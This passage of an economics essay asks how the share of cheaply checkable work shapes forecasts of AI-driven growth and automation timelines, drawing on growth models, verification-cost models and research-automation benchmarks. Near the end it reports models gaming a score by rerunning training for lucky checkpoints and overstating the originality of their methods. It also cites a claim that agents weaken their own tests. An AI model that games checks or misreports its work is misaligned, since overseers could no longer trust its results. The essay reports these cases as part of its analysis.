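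Acemoglu's inputs date from 2023 and 2024. The two experiments tested early AI assistants on short writing tasks and customer support, and the 23% comes from a study of computer vision, not language models. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) reports that Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of these choices. They arrived at 0.7 percentage points of extra TFP growth a year, while Acemoglu's figure is below 0.1. Their figure comes to about 7% over a decade, which would require AI to affect about half of GDP at a cost saving of 14.4%. Others object that the calculation covers only cheaper ways of doing existing tasks and leaves out new products and faster scientific discovery.

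AI has improved a great deal since those experiments. By the earlier calculation, GPT-5.5 saves 57% of an expert's time on GDPval tasks, even after review, so Acemoglu's figure for the saving looks too low for current systems. If the 57% saving applied to the original 4.6% of GDP, the gain would be 1.4%. However, savings on one task may not reach the finished product, as the studies of coding activity and software releases found. The evidence on how much of GDP current systems will affect within ten years is also much weaker than the evidence on time saved.

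### When the remaining tasks hold back the total

Hulten's theorem is accurate only for small changes because it keeps each task's weight in the economy fixed. Once transport is nearly free, for example, making it even cheaper is worth almost nothing, because nearly all the remaining cost of a delivered meal is in growing and cooking the food.

How the weights change depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which measures how easily more of one task's output makes up for less of another's. If σ is zero, tasks are useful only in fixed proportions, like the service described earlier that needed equal amounts of checkable and uncheckable work. If σ is very large, a firm can make up for fewer fraud searches by processing more invoices. Whenever σ is below 1, scarce tasks limit total output, however much of the other work gets done.

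The arithmetic is easiest at σ = 0.5, where 1 ÷ output is a sum with one term for each group of tasks. A group's term halves when the amount of its work doubles. At the start, each term's share of the sum equals the group's share of total cost. If checkable tasks account for half of the cost and AI then does an unlimited amount of them for free, their term falls to zero, so the sum halves and output doubles.

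The calculation so far assumes that nobody changes jobs. If the people who used to do the checkable tasks move to the remaining ones, twice as many people do those tasks, and together they get twice as much done. Output doubles again, to four times its original level.

For any share *s* that becomes free, and any σ below 1, output multiplies by

(1 − *s*)^(σ/(σ − 1)) if labour stays put, and by

(1 − *s*)^(1/(σ − 1)) if labour moves to the remaining tasks.

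The second expression is the first divided by (1 − *s*), because the workforce on the remaining tasks grows by a factor of 1/(1 − *s*). In the table below, the first figure in each cell is for labour that stays put and the second is for labour that moves. The 14.5% is the wage share, derived earlier, of tasks that are both exposed to AI and easy to learn.

| Share made free | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
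|---|---|---|---|
| 14.5% | 1.07 and 1.25 times | 1.17 and 1.37 times | 1.60 and 1.87 times |
| 50% | 1.35 and 2.69 times | 2 and 4 times | 8 and 16 times |
| 90% | 2.7 and 27 times | 10 and 100 times | 1,000 and 10,000 times |

When the share of the economy made free is small, the formula with σ = 0.5 gives a result close to that of Hulten's theorem. Making 14.5% of the economy free saves costs equal to 14.5% of GDP, so the theorem gives a gain of 14.5%. The formula gives 17% if labour stays where it is. At a share of 90%, the theorem gives a gain of 90% and the formula gives 900%, or ten times the original output.

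The figures for labour that moves assume that people produce everything without machines or land, and that anyone can do any task equally well. In practice, a payroll clerk can't quickly become a surgeon, so a real economy would probably begin near the lower figure and approach the higher one as people retrained, if they could.

Each time the remaining work halves, output multiplies by the same factor. At σ = 0.5, if labour moves to the remaining work, going from 0% free to 50% free quadruples output, and so does going from 90% to 95%. An error of five percentage points in the estimated share therefore has little effect on the forecast near the bottom of the range but a very large effect near the top.

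### How weak links slow growth

Jones and Tonetti call the tasks that hold back output "weak links", and set σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, at 0.3. They base this on estimates of how easily firms substitute capital for labour, most of which lie between 0.3 and 0.7. They argue that σ must be lower than the elasticity between capital and labour, because firms can also replace labour with capital by automating more tasks.

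They also point to computers' share of income in US private business, which fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%, even though a chip now holds about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. If σ were above 1, spending should have shifted towards computers as they got so much cheaper. This is good evidence that computing power is a poor substitute for other inputs, but nobody has estimated σ between checkable and uncheckable work.

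With σ at 0.3, even extreme automation gives modest gains. Software makes up about 2% of US GDP, and making all of it free would raise output by less than 1% if no labour moved to other work. Jones and Tonetti also consider free and unlimited AI doing all the work that people could do remotely at a computer, which they estimate at a third of GDP. Output would rise by less than a fifth.

*A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) gives an example of the work that remains for people. A computer can invert a matrix (a standard operation on a table of numbers) almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. Checks on finished work seldom cover these choices about what to work on.

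Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a summary of the published version of that article, mentions a gain of 19% if AI replaces cognitive labour worth 50% of all inputs. The formula in which labour doesn't move gives the same 19% if work worth half of GDP becomes free and σ is 0.2, or if work worth a third of GDP becomes free and σ is 0.3. Readers therefore can't work out the share from a growth figure unless they also know σ.

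History gives some support to the idea of weak links. Conversable Economist notes that US income per person has grown by about 2% a year since 1870, a period that included electrification, antibiotics and computers. These technologies did not raise the long-run rate, but they also came nowhere near automating every task, and the formula gives its largest gains when little work is left to automate.

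Jones and Tonetti also model what happens as the automated share grows. They estimate that machines did about a third of the tasks in US private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. Better machines helped mainly because firms kept using them for more tasks. They calculate that if the set of automated tasks had stayed as it was in 1950, the economy would have lost 87% of its growth in total factor productivity since then.

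They consider two cases for future growth. If machines keep improving at the rate typical of private business, growth rises only to 2.5% a year by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than it would be with steady growth. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth exceeds 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. In that case the model's output becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people.

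In the slower case, growth over the next 75 years looks the same whether machines eventually do every task or people keep 3% of tasks forever. Whether some work will never be automated may therefore matter little for growth in this century.

The weakest part of the study is its measure of automation. Jones and Tonetti had ChatGPT list the tasks in each industry and label how far machines had taken over each one in each decade. These labels imply that machines' productivity on a task grew at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people's. If automation proceeded half as fast as ChatGPT judged, that lower bound falls to 0.1 points, and most of the evidence for fast-improving machines disappears. The paper is preliminary, and Jones and Tonetti warn that its numbers may change.

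AI optimists argue that the forecasts are too low. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes the disagreement largely to how seriously economists take production bottlenecks. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) predicts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, mainly on the grounds that automation will come earlier than Jones assumes. It also objects to Jones's assumption that the set of tasks is fixed. That assumption matters because uncheckable work holds back less of the economy if customers can switch to new products that need little of it. Jones and Tonetti reply in part by treating inventions as new ways to do old tasks, as when a tractor replaces an ox for tilling soil, but this fits farming better than it fits products that nobody made before.

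### Checking as the bottleneck

In these models, the tasks that hold back output are ones that machines don't yet do. Catalini and colleagues place the bottleneck in people's capacity to check what machines have done. They give every task two costs. The cost to automate it falls as computing power and accumulated knowledge grow. The cost to verify it is

checker's wage × time until the result is known ÷ checker's experience.

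Experience lowers the cost of checking because an expert can often anticipate a result that a novice would have to wait for, but experts also earn more. If a checker with twice the experience takes half the time but earns three times the pay, the check costs 1.5 times as much.

The time in this formula is the length of the wait, not the hours of labour. Catalini and colleagues justify this by treating a check as a period of liability, during which an error may still come to light. Under their formula, a population forecast is extremely expensive to check, even though nobody has to check anything during the decades of waiting.

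Firms give a task to AI if automating it costs less than paying a person to do it. People can afford to check the task if the check costs less than a budget that depends on what is at stake. These two conditions divide all work into four zones. In a hypothetical economy with 100 equally valuable tasks, the zones might look like this.

| | People can afford to check it | People can't afford to check it |
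|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | Safe industrial zone: 35 tasks | Runaway risk zone: 25 tasks |
| **Expensive to automate** | Human artisan zone: 15 tasks | Pure tacit zone: 25 tasks |

Payroll probably belongs in the safe industrial zone and washing dishes in the human artisan zone. An AI-written merger strategy would fall in the runaway risk zone, because firms can produce it cheaply but may wait years to learn whether it was sound.

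AI can do 60 of these tasks cheaply, and people can afford to check 50. Catalini and colleagues call the difference, here 10 tasks, the measurability gap. As they acknowledge, the gap can understate how many tasks are cheap to automate but too expensive to check. There are 25 such tasks in this example, but the gap is only 10 because the subtraction also counts the 15 artisan tasks, which people can afford to check but AI can't do cheaply.

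Now suppose that computing power grows until AI can do all 100 tasks cheaply. The safe zone stops growing at 50 tasks, and the other 50 are in the runaway risk zone. This result follows from Catalini and colleagues' model, in which enough computing power makes every task cheap to automate, but the safely automated share can never exceed the share that people can afford to check. That limit falls if people lose experience because they no longer do the work themselves.

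The derivation takes computing power, the checker's wage and the checking budget from outside the core model. It applies a large penalty when AI checks AI, to account for shared blind spots. Most importantly, it assumes rather than shows that AI work adds to output only if people can afford to check it, and that unchecked work has no value, uses up resources and builds up hidden risk.

Nobody has measured the main quantities, including the checking budget, the wait for results and the checkers' experience, for a representative set of tasks across the economy, so the sizes of the four zones are unknown. A good estimate of the share of work with cheap acceptance checks would be the closest match to the 50 tasks in the example. Ratings of training checks would not match as well, because they describe what AI can practise.

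A limit on the verifiable share of AI work doesn't imply a strict cap on the value AI can create, though Catalini and colleagues also claim that people's capacity for checking sets one. In their production equation, useful AI work equals the verifiable share times the total amount of AI work. If the share stays at 50% and AI does ten times as much work, the useful work also increases tenfold. They combine this work with work that resists measurement using an elasticity of substitution of 1, which means that a limit on one input doesn't cap output.

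There would be a cap only if people ran out of time for checking, as they do in Gan's equation. Catalini and colleagues note that someone who can judge one AI agent's work may be unable to judge the work of a hundred at once, but in their core model the cost of one check doesn't rise with the number of checks. They acknowledge that a shortage of experts could raise wages and make fewer tasks affordable to check, but they don't work out how much wages would rise.

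Unchecked work could also do enough damage to cancel the gains. In the model, damage grows with the amount of unchecked AI work and with how far AI has drifted from what people intended. Suppose AI produces 1,000 reports, people leave half of them unchecked, and a tenth of those are harmful. There would be 50 harmful reports, or 500 if AI produced ten times as many reports and the proportions stayed the same. Whether the damage exceeds the value of the good reports depends on how harmful the bad ones are, which is also unmeasured.

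### Work that growth may not need

Even if people can never check some work, the economy may be able to grow without more of it. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, separates bottleneck work from supplementary work. A task is a bottleneck if output can grow without limit only when the amount of that task, or the value of an extra unit of it, also grows without limit. Possible examples include producing energy, delivering goods and advancing science. The amount of supplementary work can stay the same while everything else grows, and its price won't rise without limit. Restrepo suggests arts and crafts, hospitality, design and judicial work as examples.

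Suppose live theatre makes up 1% of an economy, and everything else then grows tenfold while the number of performances stays the same. If ticket prices triple, theatre shrinks to about 0.3% of the economy and doesn't hold back growth. The formula with a single σ can't represent this case, because it makes the value of a task with fixed output rise without limit as the rest of the economy grows.

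Restrepo makes the strong assumptions that enough computing power can do all valuable work, including therapy, without human guidance, and that computing power keeps growing without limit. AI then eventually does all bottleneck work, though people may do some of it too. Output grows at the same rate as computing power, and labour's share of income falls towards zero, although people can still earn wages. In such an economy, a share of the wage bill would describe a shrinking part of output, so it would be a poor guide to growth whether it was high or low.

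Restrepo's argument answers Catalini and colleagues only if uncheckable work is mostly supplementary. Restrepo's examples are mixed. Design and literature are matters of taste, and growth could plausibly continue without more of them. But Restrepo also lists decision-making, national security and scientific research as possible bottlenecks, and all three include work that is very hard to check. For these, Restrepo assumes that AI needs no human guidance and does not model how anyone would know that the work was good. The distinction between bottleneck and supplementary work shows that uncheckable work doesn't have to slow growth, but nobody has sorted actual tasks into the two groups.

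### Paying for work that nobody checks

People already pay for work that they can't judge, such as surgery and legal advice, and GDP counts those payments. Buyers rely instead on licences, reputations and the right to sue. Unchecked AI work would presumably have some value too.

Liability can replace most individual checks. Suppose a company uses AI to draft 50,000 contracts a year, and 1% contain an error that costs the client $50,000. A lawyer's full review costs $800 per contract. If the company instead promises to pay for all errors, it can expect claims to average $500 per contract. To learn the error rate, it has lawyers review a random 5,000 contracts, which adds $80 per contract when spread over all 50,000. The total is $580 per contract, which is less than the $800 for a full review, even though 45,000 contracts go unchecked.

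Catalini and colleagues allow for some of this. In their model, insurance and liability can raise the checking budget, which moves tasks out of the runaway risk zone. They also expect firms to sell guarantees along with AI work. But in the contract example, the cost of a full review never has to fall below the budget, because someone checks a sample and a price covers the remaining errors. A task-by-task measure of affordable checking would miss that possibility.

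A guarantee helps only if clients eventually notice the errors, can trace them to the contract and can collect from a company that still exists. Thousands of contracts from the same AI model may also contain the same mistake, so the claims could all arrive at once. Reputation is also weaker for AI models, because developers replace them every few months, while a surgeon builds a record over decades. The reply is strongest for work whose faults appear within a few years and cost a predictable amount, and weakest for work such as pension advice or national security.

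### Which disagreements depend on the share

Acemoglu and his critics disagree about how much of GDP AI will affect and how much it will reduce the cost of the affected tasks. The elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) hardly matters when the effects are only a few percent. A better estimate of the checkable share would narrow the dispute a little, mainly by showing how many tasks firms could safely hand over to AI.

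Jones and Tonetti disagree with AI optimists mostly about σ and the pace of automation. Both sides could accept that half of today's work is checkable and still forecast very different growth, because they disagree about how much the other half limits output and how soon machines will do it.

Restrepo disagrees with Catalini and colleagues about whether AI's work needs human checks at all, and whether growth depends on the work that people can't check. Measuring the share wouldn't settle either question. The disagreement over reputation and liability is about what should count toward the share, because it depends on whether work can be useful when people check only a sample of it.

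For growth, the change in the share matters as well as its level. If labour moves freely and AI does checkable work for free,

growth rate = rate at which the remaining work shrinks ÷ (1 − σ).

Jones and Tonetti estimate that the share of tasks done by people in US private business has shrunk by about 1.7% a year. With σ at 0.3, the formula gives growth of 2.4% a year, whether people still do 70% of tasks or 20%. If the checkable share never changed, output would jump once, and growth from this source would then stop.

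Forecasting growth therefore requires estimates of the share from at least two dates, made with the same definition. Lowering the cut-off for the verification scores from 7 to 6 raises the estimated share from about 15% to 25%. An economist who mistook that for a real change over ten years would calculate 20% more output from the formula, even though no task had become easier to check.

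## Going from the share to AI timelines

A share of checkable work has no date attached, and a growth forecast needs one. Some people try to get the date from the share itself. If only a small part of paid work is cheap to check, they reason, AI will take a long time to transform the economy. Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

1. AI becomes excellent only at tasks that software can score.
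2. Those tasks make up a small share of paid work.
3. The share grows slowly.
4. AI can't transform the economy without doing much of the other work too.

These scores are checks used in training. A client's ability to recognise a good contract helps an AI system practise drafting one only if someone turns that ability into a training reward.

### Why a score might matter so much

Karpathy compares AI with the computers of the 1980s. To forecast their effect on jobs, one would have asked which tasks a programmer could write down as fixed rules, such as typing or bookkeeping. With AI, he thinks, one should ask which tasks a system can practise, given the fresh starts, many attempts and automatic rewards described earlier. On other tasks it must imitate people or generalise from skills learned elsewhere, and Karpathy expects less from both methods.

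Wei makes a similar claim, called "verifier's law", that AI is easier to train on tasks that are easier to verify. The best tasks for training have five properties. Everyone agrees on what a good solution is, each check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the results closely track quality, and the score ranks solutions instead of just passing or failing them. Payroll work has most of these properties, and writing a eulogy arguably has none.

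Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026), in *Data-Driven Automation*, supply an economic mechanism. In their model, doing a task produces data about it, the data make machines better at the task, and firms switch to machines once these are cheaper than workers. A machine's productivity at a task is

*f* × (data)^η,

where η lies between 0 and 1, so each extra piece of data helps less than the last. The factor *f* varies between tasks. Farboodi and colleagues mention several possible reasons for this, and one of them, for which they cite Karpathy, is that easily verified tasks may yield useful data faster. If η is 0.5, a task with a tenth of another's *f* needs 100 times as much data to reach the same productivity.

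In the basic model, machines eventually do every task unless tasks are very close substitutes. But the share left to people shrinks more and more slowly, following a power law. For example, it might be 40% after 10 years, 20% after 20, 10% after 40 and 5% after 80. People keep doing these tasks, even though machines could do them, because computing power is worth more on other tasks.

This is the most careful support for expecting a long wait, but the slow tail assumes a fixed stock of machines. When Farboodi and colleagues let the stock grow, output explodes. The wait also depends on how useful data from one task is for others. If a core of closely related tasks shares data freely but little reaches the rest of the economy, machines quickly take over the core while people keep doing most other work. If data spreads easily, the other work follows sooner. The model allows for both cases, so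 we can't use it to tell which one describes AI.

### Getting good without a score

Verifier's law predicts that AI will solve every solvable task that is easy to verify. The argument for long AI timelines assumes the converse, that AI won't come to excel at tasks that are hard to verify. The law wouldn't prove this even if it held without exception.

Wei's evidence is that most benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI has solved them. But Wei also points out that a benchmark that is hard to score would be unlikely to become popular. The record of solved benchmarks would therefore look much the same if AI had been improving just as fast at tasks that are hard to verify.

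Mathematics shows how far AI can get when a program checks the work. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* reports that in November 2026 Levent Alpöge released a proof, found with Anthropic's Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. The proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and Lean's community certified it the next day, sooner than anyone could have read it. Alpöge says he guided the approach until Claude outpaced him near the end, so automatic checking didn't remove the need for human judgement about where to look.

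AI has improved more gradually at work that people judge. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) collected more than 17,000 ratings of AI's work on over 3,000 O\*NET tasks that involve text, from people with experience of the job. An answer succeeded if the rater thought a manager would accept it without edits as at least minimally sufficient. On tasks that take a person three to four hours, the success rate rose from about 50% in the second quarter of 2024 to about 65% in the third quarter of 2025. The failure rate was halving every 2.4 to 3.2 years. If that continues, AI will succeed 80% to 95% of the time on most such tasks by 2029.

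That is fast progress, but acceptable work is a modest standard. The curves that Mertens and colleagues fitted to old and new models together imply that about 59% of answers to a four-hour task were good enough to accept, but only about 25% were of superior quality. AI therefore doesn't seem to need work that can be scored cheaply to become useful, though it may still need it to surpass the best people, as it has in parts of mathematics.

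The comparison is imperfect because some of those text tasks can also be checked cheaply. But Mertens and colleagues worked from O\*NET's task list, as did Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink, so a researcher could match the success rates to the verification scores task by task. If success has risen much faster on tasks with high verification scores, AI progress probably does depend on cheap checks.

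More recent results also fit the gradual picture. Scores on GDPval and the Remote Labor Index have climbed, as described earlier. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested AI on work from their own organisation, Epoch AI, including graphic design and planning research projects, and marked it by the standards they apply to people. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored 65% on average. AI had failed every task in a smaller, earlier attempt by a colleague, although passing a task is harder than earning partial credit.

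Language models also learned to write passable essays by imitating large amounts of text, before developers trained them heavily on scored problems. Abundant examples can evidently make up for a missing score to some extent, so even the order in which AI learns tasks doesn't exactly match how easily they can be checked.

### How work becomes checkable

The closest available figure for training checks is the 14% to 28% of O\*NET tasks derived earlier from the RL Feasibility Index. This share is small, but it leaves out physical work and depends on an arbitrary cut-off. More importantly for a forecast, people can raise it by building new checks, using several methods with different costs.

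One is to measure something that nobody measured before. For physical work, this can be done with a camera and an AI model that interprets what it records. *FLORA* (2026) describes such a model, which scores robots' attempts at tasks. On 2,831 attempts that people had graded from 1 to 5, its scores were off by an average of 0.40 points, compared with 0.55 for GPT-6 Astra. That makes many robot tasks rewardable but leaves Karpathy's other conditions unmet, because the robot still works in real time and someone still has to reset the task between attempts, for example by dirtying the plates again.

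Firms can also keep better records. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink mention that Meta has begun capturing employees' mouse movements, keystrokes and screenshots to train AI agents. Recordings like these give AI something to imitate, but they don't show whether the work was good. To learn that, a firm has to link each piece of work to a later result, such as whether a customer reopened a support ticket. This reduces privacy and takes time, and the result may depend on things the worker didn't control, such as a customer giving up without reopening the ticket.

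Simulation removes the waiting, because an AI system can repeat a simulated task as often as its developer likes. Start-ups now build virtual workplaces for this, with an email inbox, a chat account and a web browser. *FinCUABuild* (2026) divides simulated financial work into checkpoints that a program can verify, such as whether the AI updated a file or moved a figure from one application to another. The AI can reach a checkpoint by any valid route, which avoids some of the excessive strictness of software tests. However, someone has to design each workflow, and a program can more easily check whether the right figure reached the spreadsheet than whether buying a company was a good idea.

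For work with no exact answer, developers can pay experts to write rubrics. *Ignorance or Incompetence?* (2026) describes a strict version in which an attempt earns a reward only if it meets every criterion. With ten independent criteria and an 80% chance of meeting each, about 11% of attempts earn a reward. With a 50% chance, only one in 1,024 does, and the system has almost nothing to learn from. The paper acknowledges this problem and records which criterion failed, so that developers can see what went wrong. Partial credit would give the system more to learn from, but it could also reward a legal memo that meets nine criteria and cites a case that doesn't exist.

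Cunningham (2025), in *LLM verification*, expects machine-checked documents to spread well beyond mathematics and programming. He imagines a blog post that comes with a checklist showing that several AI models found it accurate, consistent, novel and readable. Pesce (2026), in *Defending the Loop*, argues that AI agents can improve anything they can score, but that most scores can be gamed, and an agent with permission to change its own tests will weaken them. He makes an exception for formal proof, as long as its assumptions hold. A writer could game Cunningham's checklist by revising a post until the models approved of it.

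Wei points out that most of the effort of checking can come before anyone attempts the task, as when a teacher prepares an answer key, which makes the cost fairly easy to estimate. Suppose a developer wants 500 training problems for one kind of task, and each takes an expert 40 hours to build at $100 an hour. Those problems would cost $2 million. Building as many for each of the 425 tasks that cover half of the wages in Bouquet and Sheffi's sample would cost $850 million, while employers pay well over a trillion dollars a year for those tasks. Even at ten times that cost, money would hardly be an obstacle.

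Spending more won't make every task checkable, though. The calculation assumes that 500 problems represent the task reasonably well and that an expert can write down what good work looks like. It doesn't apply when the answer won't be known until later, as with a drug's rare harms, or when experts disagree about what good work is. The checkable share could therefore grow quickly in routine office work and hardly at all in medicine or strategy. No one knows how fast it is growing overall, because no estimates from different dates use the same definition.

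### Whether AI research would be enough

The long wait also depends on today's AI having to learn the unscored work. If AI becomes very good at AI research, it could help build better AI, which would do still more research. The later systems might learn unscored work from fewer examples, or judge it well enough that AI could be trained on their judgments. A few scored tasks would then be enough to start with, provided they included most of AI research.

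Like most jobs, research mixes scored and unscored tasks. If half the work is scored and AI does that half ten times as fast, while the other half takes as long as before, research as a whole goes only 1.8 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.55). If 90% of the work is scored, it goes 5.3 times as fast. The argument therefore depends on how much of AI research can be scored cheaply and on how well AI does the rest.

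*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compared how well AI models and human experts choose experiments. The model or expert decided which experiments to run to improve a result, such as the performance of a small language model, and the same AI agent wrote the code in every attempt. Each attempt could use one AI chip for 40 hours. If the best expert attempt needed all 40 hours to reach a score and a model reached it in 20, the model was twice as efficient. Across eight tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best attempts by 24 experts, though with so few tasks the true figure could be anywhere from 1.15 to 4.4. A run cost about $280 with the model, compared with $9,100 with an expert.

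These tasks were designed to be scored quickly, usually in under ten minutes, and the researcher could see the result of each experiment on a set of practice data. To find out how much this mattered, Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the practice scores on four tasks and didn't reveal how they would score the final result. Claude Opus 5.0, an older model, fell from 1.12 times the experts' efficiency to 0.54, and Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 0.14 to 0.057. The comparison is unfair to the AI because the experts had practice scores, and with only four tasks the drops could be due to chance. Still, the models made progress without the scores. They built their own tests in almost every run, and Opus 5.0 often found public data similar to what it guessed was in the hidden test.

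Efficiency on these tasks has doubled about every three months since December 2025, but the quality of the final results has doubled only every 14.6 months. Efficiency can grow faster than quality because late improvements are slow. If an expert spends the last 20 hours on a small gain, a model that is only slightly better can reach the same score in half the time. A forecaster who used the three-month figure for research quality would therefore greatly overestimate how fast it improves.

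Jaffe and Sherburn also had an AI model classify 540 of the AI's final submissions by originality. None contained a newly invented component, but neither did any of the experts' submissions, so the tasks may not have called for invention.

Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) tested invention more directly. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of chip time to devise a training method that would match the improvement from a recent human method neither model had seen. Sol's method achieved 15% of that improvement, after an adjustment for how much it slowed training, while Fable 5's method brought no improvement. The human method was good enough to publish, so a typical human researcher with the same budget might also have fallen well short.

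Software can measure the gain in this test, but each measurement requires a training run, and a person has to judge whether the method is new. Even the measured gain was easy to game. Both models reran nearly identical training to get a better score by luck, and Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Both also exaggerated the originality of their methods in their write-ups. Owen and Bye conclude that a person would have to check all of the research carefully, which reduces the benefit of automating it.

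Newer models whose training data probably included the human method still didn't match its score, and neither did Fable 5 when Epoch AI gave it the original paper. Coming up with the idea was evidently not the only obstacle.

There is no cheap way to score choices about which research to do. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked AI models to pick the better of two proposals for AI safety research and compared their answers with experts' preferences. The experts' estimated agreement with each other was 53% before they discussed the proposals and 68% afterwards when they felt strongly. It rose to 77% after Baig and colleagues kept only the pairs with clearly different scores. On those 92 pairs, the best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the experts 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

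In November, Sarah Wang reran the test with newer models and reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* that two of them scored near chance and one below it. Each model's score is uncertain by about 10 percentage points, so the newer models may not be worse than Fable 5. But if skill at scored research carried over readily to judging proposals, they should have improved. In a LessWrong discussion of *TASTE*, one of the benchmark's developers doubted that training on one hard-to-verify research benchmark would improve performance on others much. However, a model with better judgement than the experts would lose marks on the test wherever it disagreed with them.

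The three tests suggest that AI does best in the parts of research that have a quick score. That fits the view that AI needs such a score, though the tests also differ in difficulty and in the models they used. They don't measure how much faster research goes when people and AI work together. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's assessment of Anthropic, in which METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the acceleration, with wide uncertainty, to AI doing AI research. So AI can speed up research considerably before it can do all of it.

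People still make many of the choices that have no score. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (November 2026), they set research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. Anthropic has put the human share of decisions about direction at under 10%, as reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*. The number of decisions is a poor guide to how much they matter, as wages were for the manager who chose which product to build, because one decision about direction can determine whether months of experiments were worth running.

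### Forecasters who disagree

In November 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel shortened his AI timelines in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*. Earlier that year, he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030, largely because AI has advanced so quickly in mathematics.

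Mathematics is good evidence about work that can be checked cheaply and reliably, which includes some AI research. Patel's forecast for AI researchers therefore requires only a moderate extrapolation, from proofs to experiments with measurable results. His forecast for every field requires skill to carry over to therapy, diplomacy and drug development within about four years. The *TASTE* results don't yet show skill carrying over in this way even within AI research.

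Later that month, the researcher Ege Erdil took part in a debate that Patel published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. He gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and his median estimate for full automation was 2040. Erdil has been sceptical of the route through AI research for some time. In a 2025 essay with Matthew Barnett, *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, he argued that research needs experiments and computing power as well as thought, so adding many AI researchers would speed it up less than one might expect.

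The two forecasts are ten years apart partly because they predict different things. AI could match the best accountants in 2030 and still take years to replace most accountants. The rest of the gap comes from disagreement over how far AI research can speed itself up and how well its gains carry over to other work. Neither forecaster would have to change his date if he learned that the checkable share was 20% instead of 30%.

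Some formal forecasts are more sensitive to new evidence than this, though the input that moves them isn't the share. Jaffe and Sherburn put the *TasteVal* trend into the AI Futures Model, a published forecasting model, and its median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation because it assumes that progress on small tasks that can be scored quickly matches progress in frontier research.

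### Putting a share into a forecast

A share is most useful as evidence about which tasks AI will learn first. To get dates, a forecaster has to add three assumptions: when AI will master the scored tasks, how much longer the unscored ones will take, and how many years firms will need to adopt AI. The table shows two hypothetical forecasts of when AI will do half of today's paid work.

| | Quick transfer | Slow transfer |
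|---|---|---|
| AI masters scored tasks | 2028 | 2030 |
| Extra years for unscored tasks | 2 | 15 |
| Years for adoption | 5 | 10 |
| **Half of work automated if the share is 25%** | **2035** | **2055** |
| **Half of work automated if the share is 40%** | **2035** | **2055** |
| **Half of work automated if the share is 60%** | **2033** | **2040** |

Raising the share from 25% to 40% doesn't change the date, because AI still needs some unscored tasks to reach half. Raising it to 60% brings the date forward by 2 years if skills transfer quickly and by 15 if they transfer slowly. In a real forecast, the date would shift more gradually as the share rises, since AI doesn't learn all unscored tasks in the same year. But the share will still matter most to people who doubt that skills transfer well.

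The extra years for unscored tasks are the hardest figure to estimate. A forecaster could start by tracking success rates on tasks with low verification scores, using ratings like those Mertens and colleagues collected. If those rates rise as fast as those for scored tasks, the extra wait should be short.

Adoption also depends on more than AI's ability. *AI and Scale* (2026), published by the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, models firms that must pay a fixed cost to train a computer vision system for their own tasks. Large firms can spread this cost over more work, so they automate first. The paper projects that 23% of firms, accounting for 60% of employment, will have adopted the technology by 2035. The fixed cost may be lower for language models, which often need no firm-specific training.

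Checkability also affects adoption, through acceptance checks rather than training checks. A company may decline to use an AI system that has learned to write merger strategies if nobody there can tell whether a strategy is sound. A forecaster therefore needs one share based on training checks to judge what AI will learn first, and another based on acceptance checks to judge what firms will let it do.
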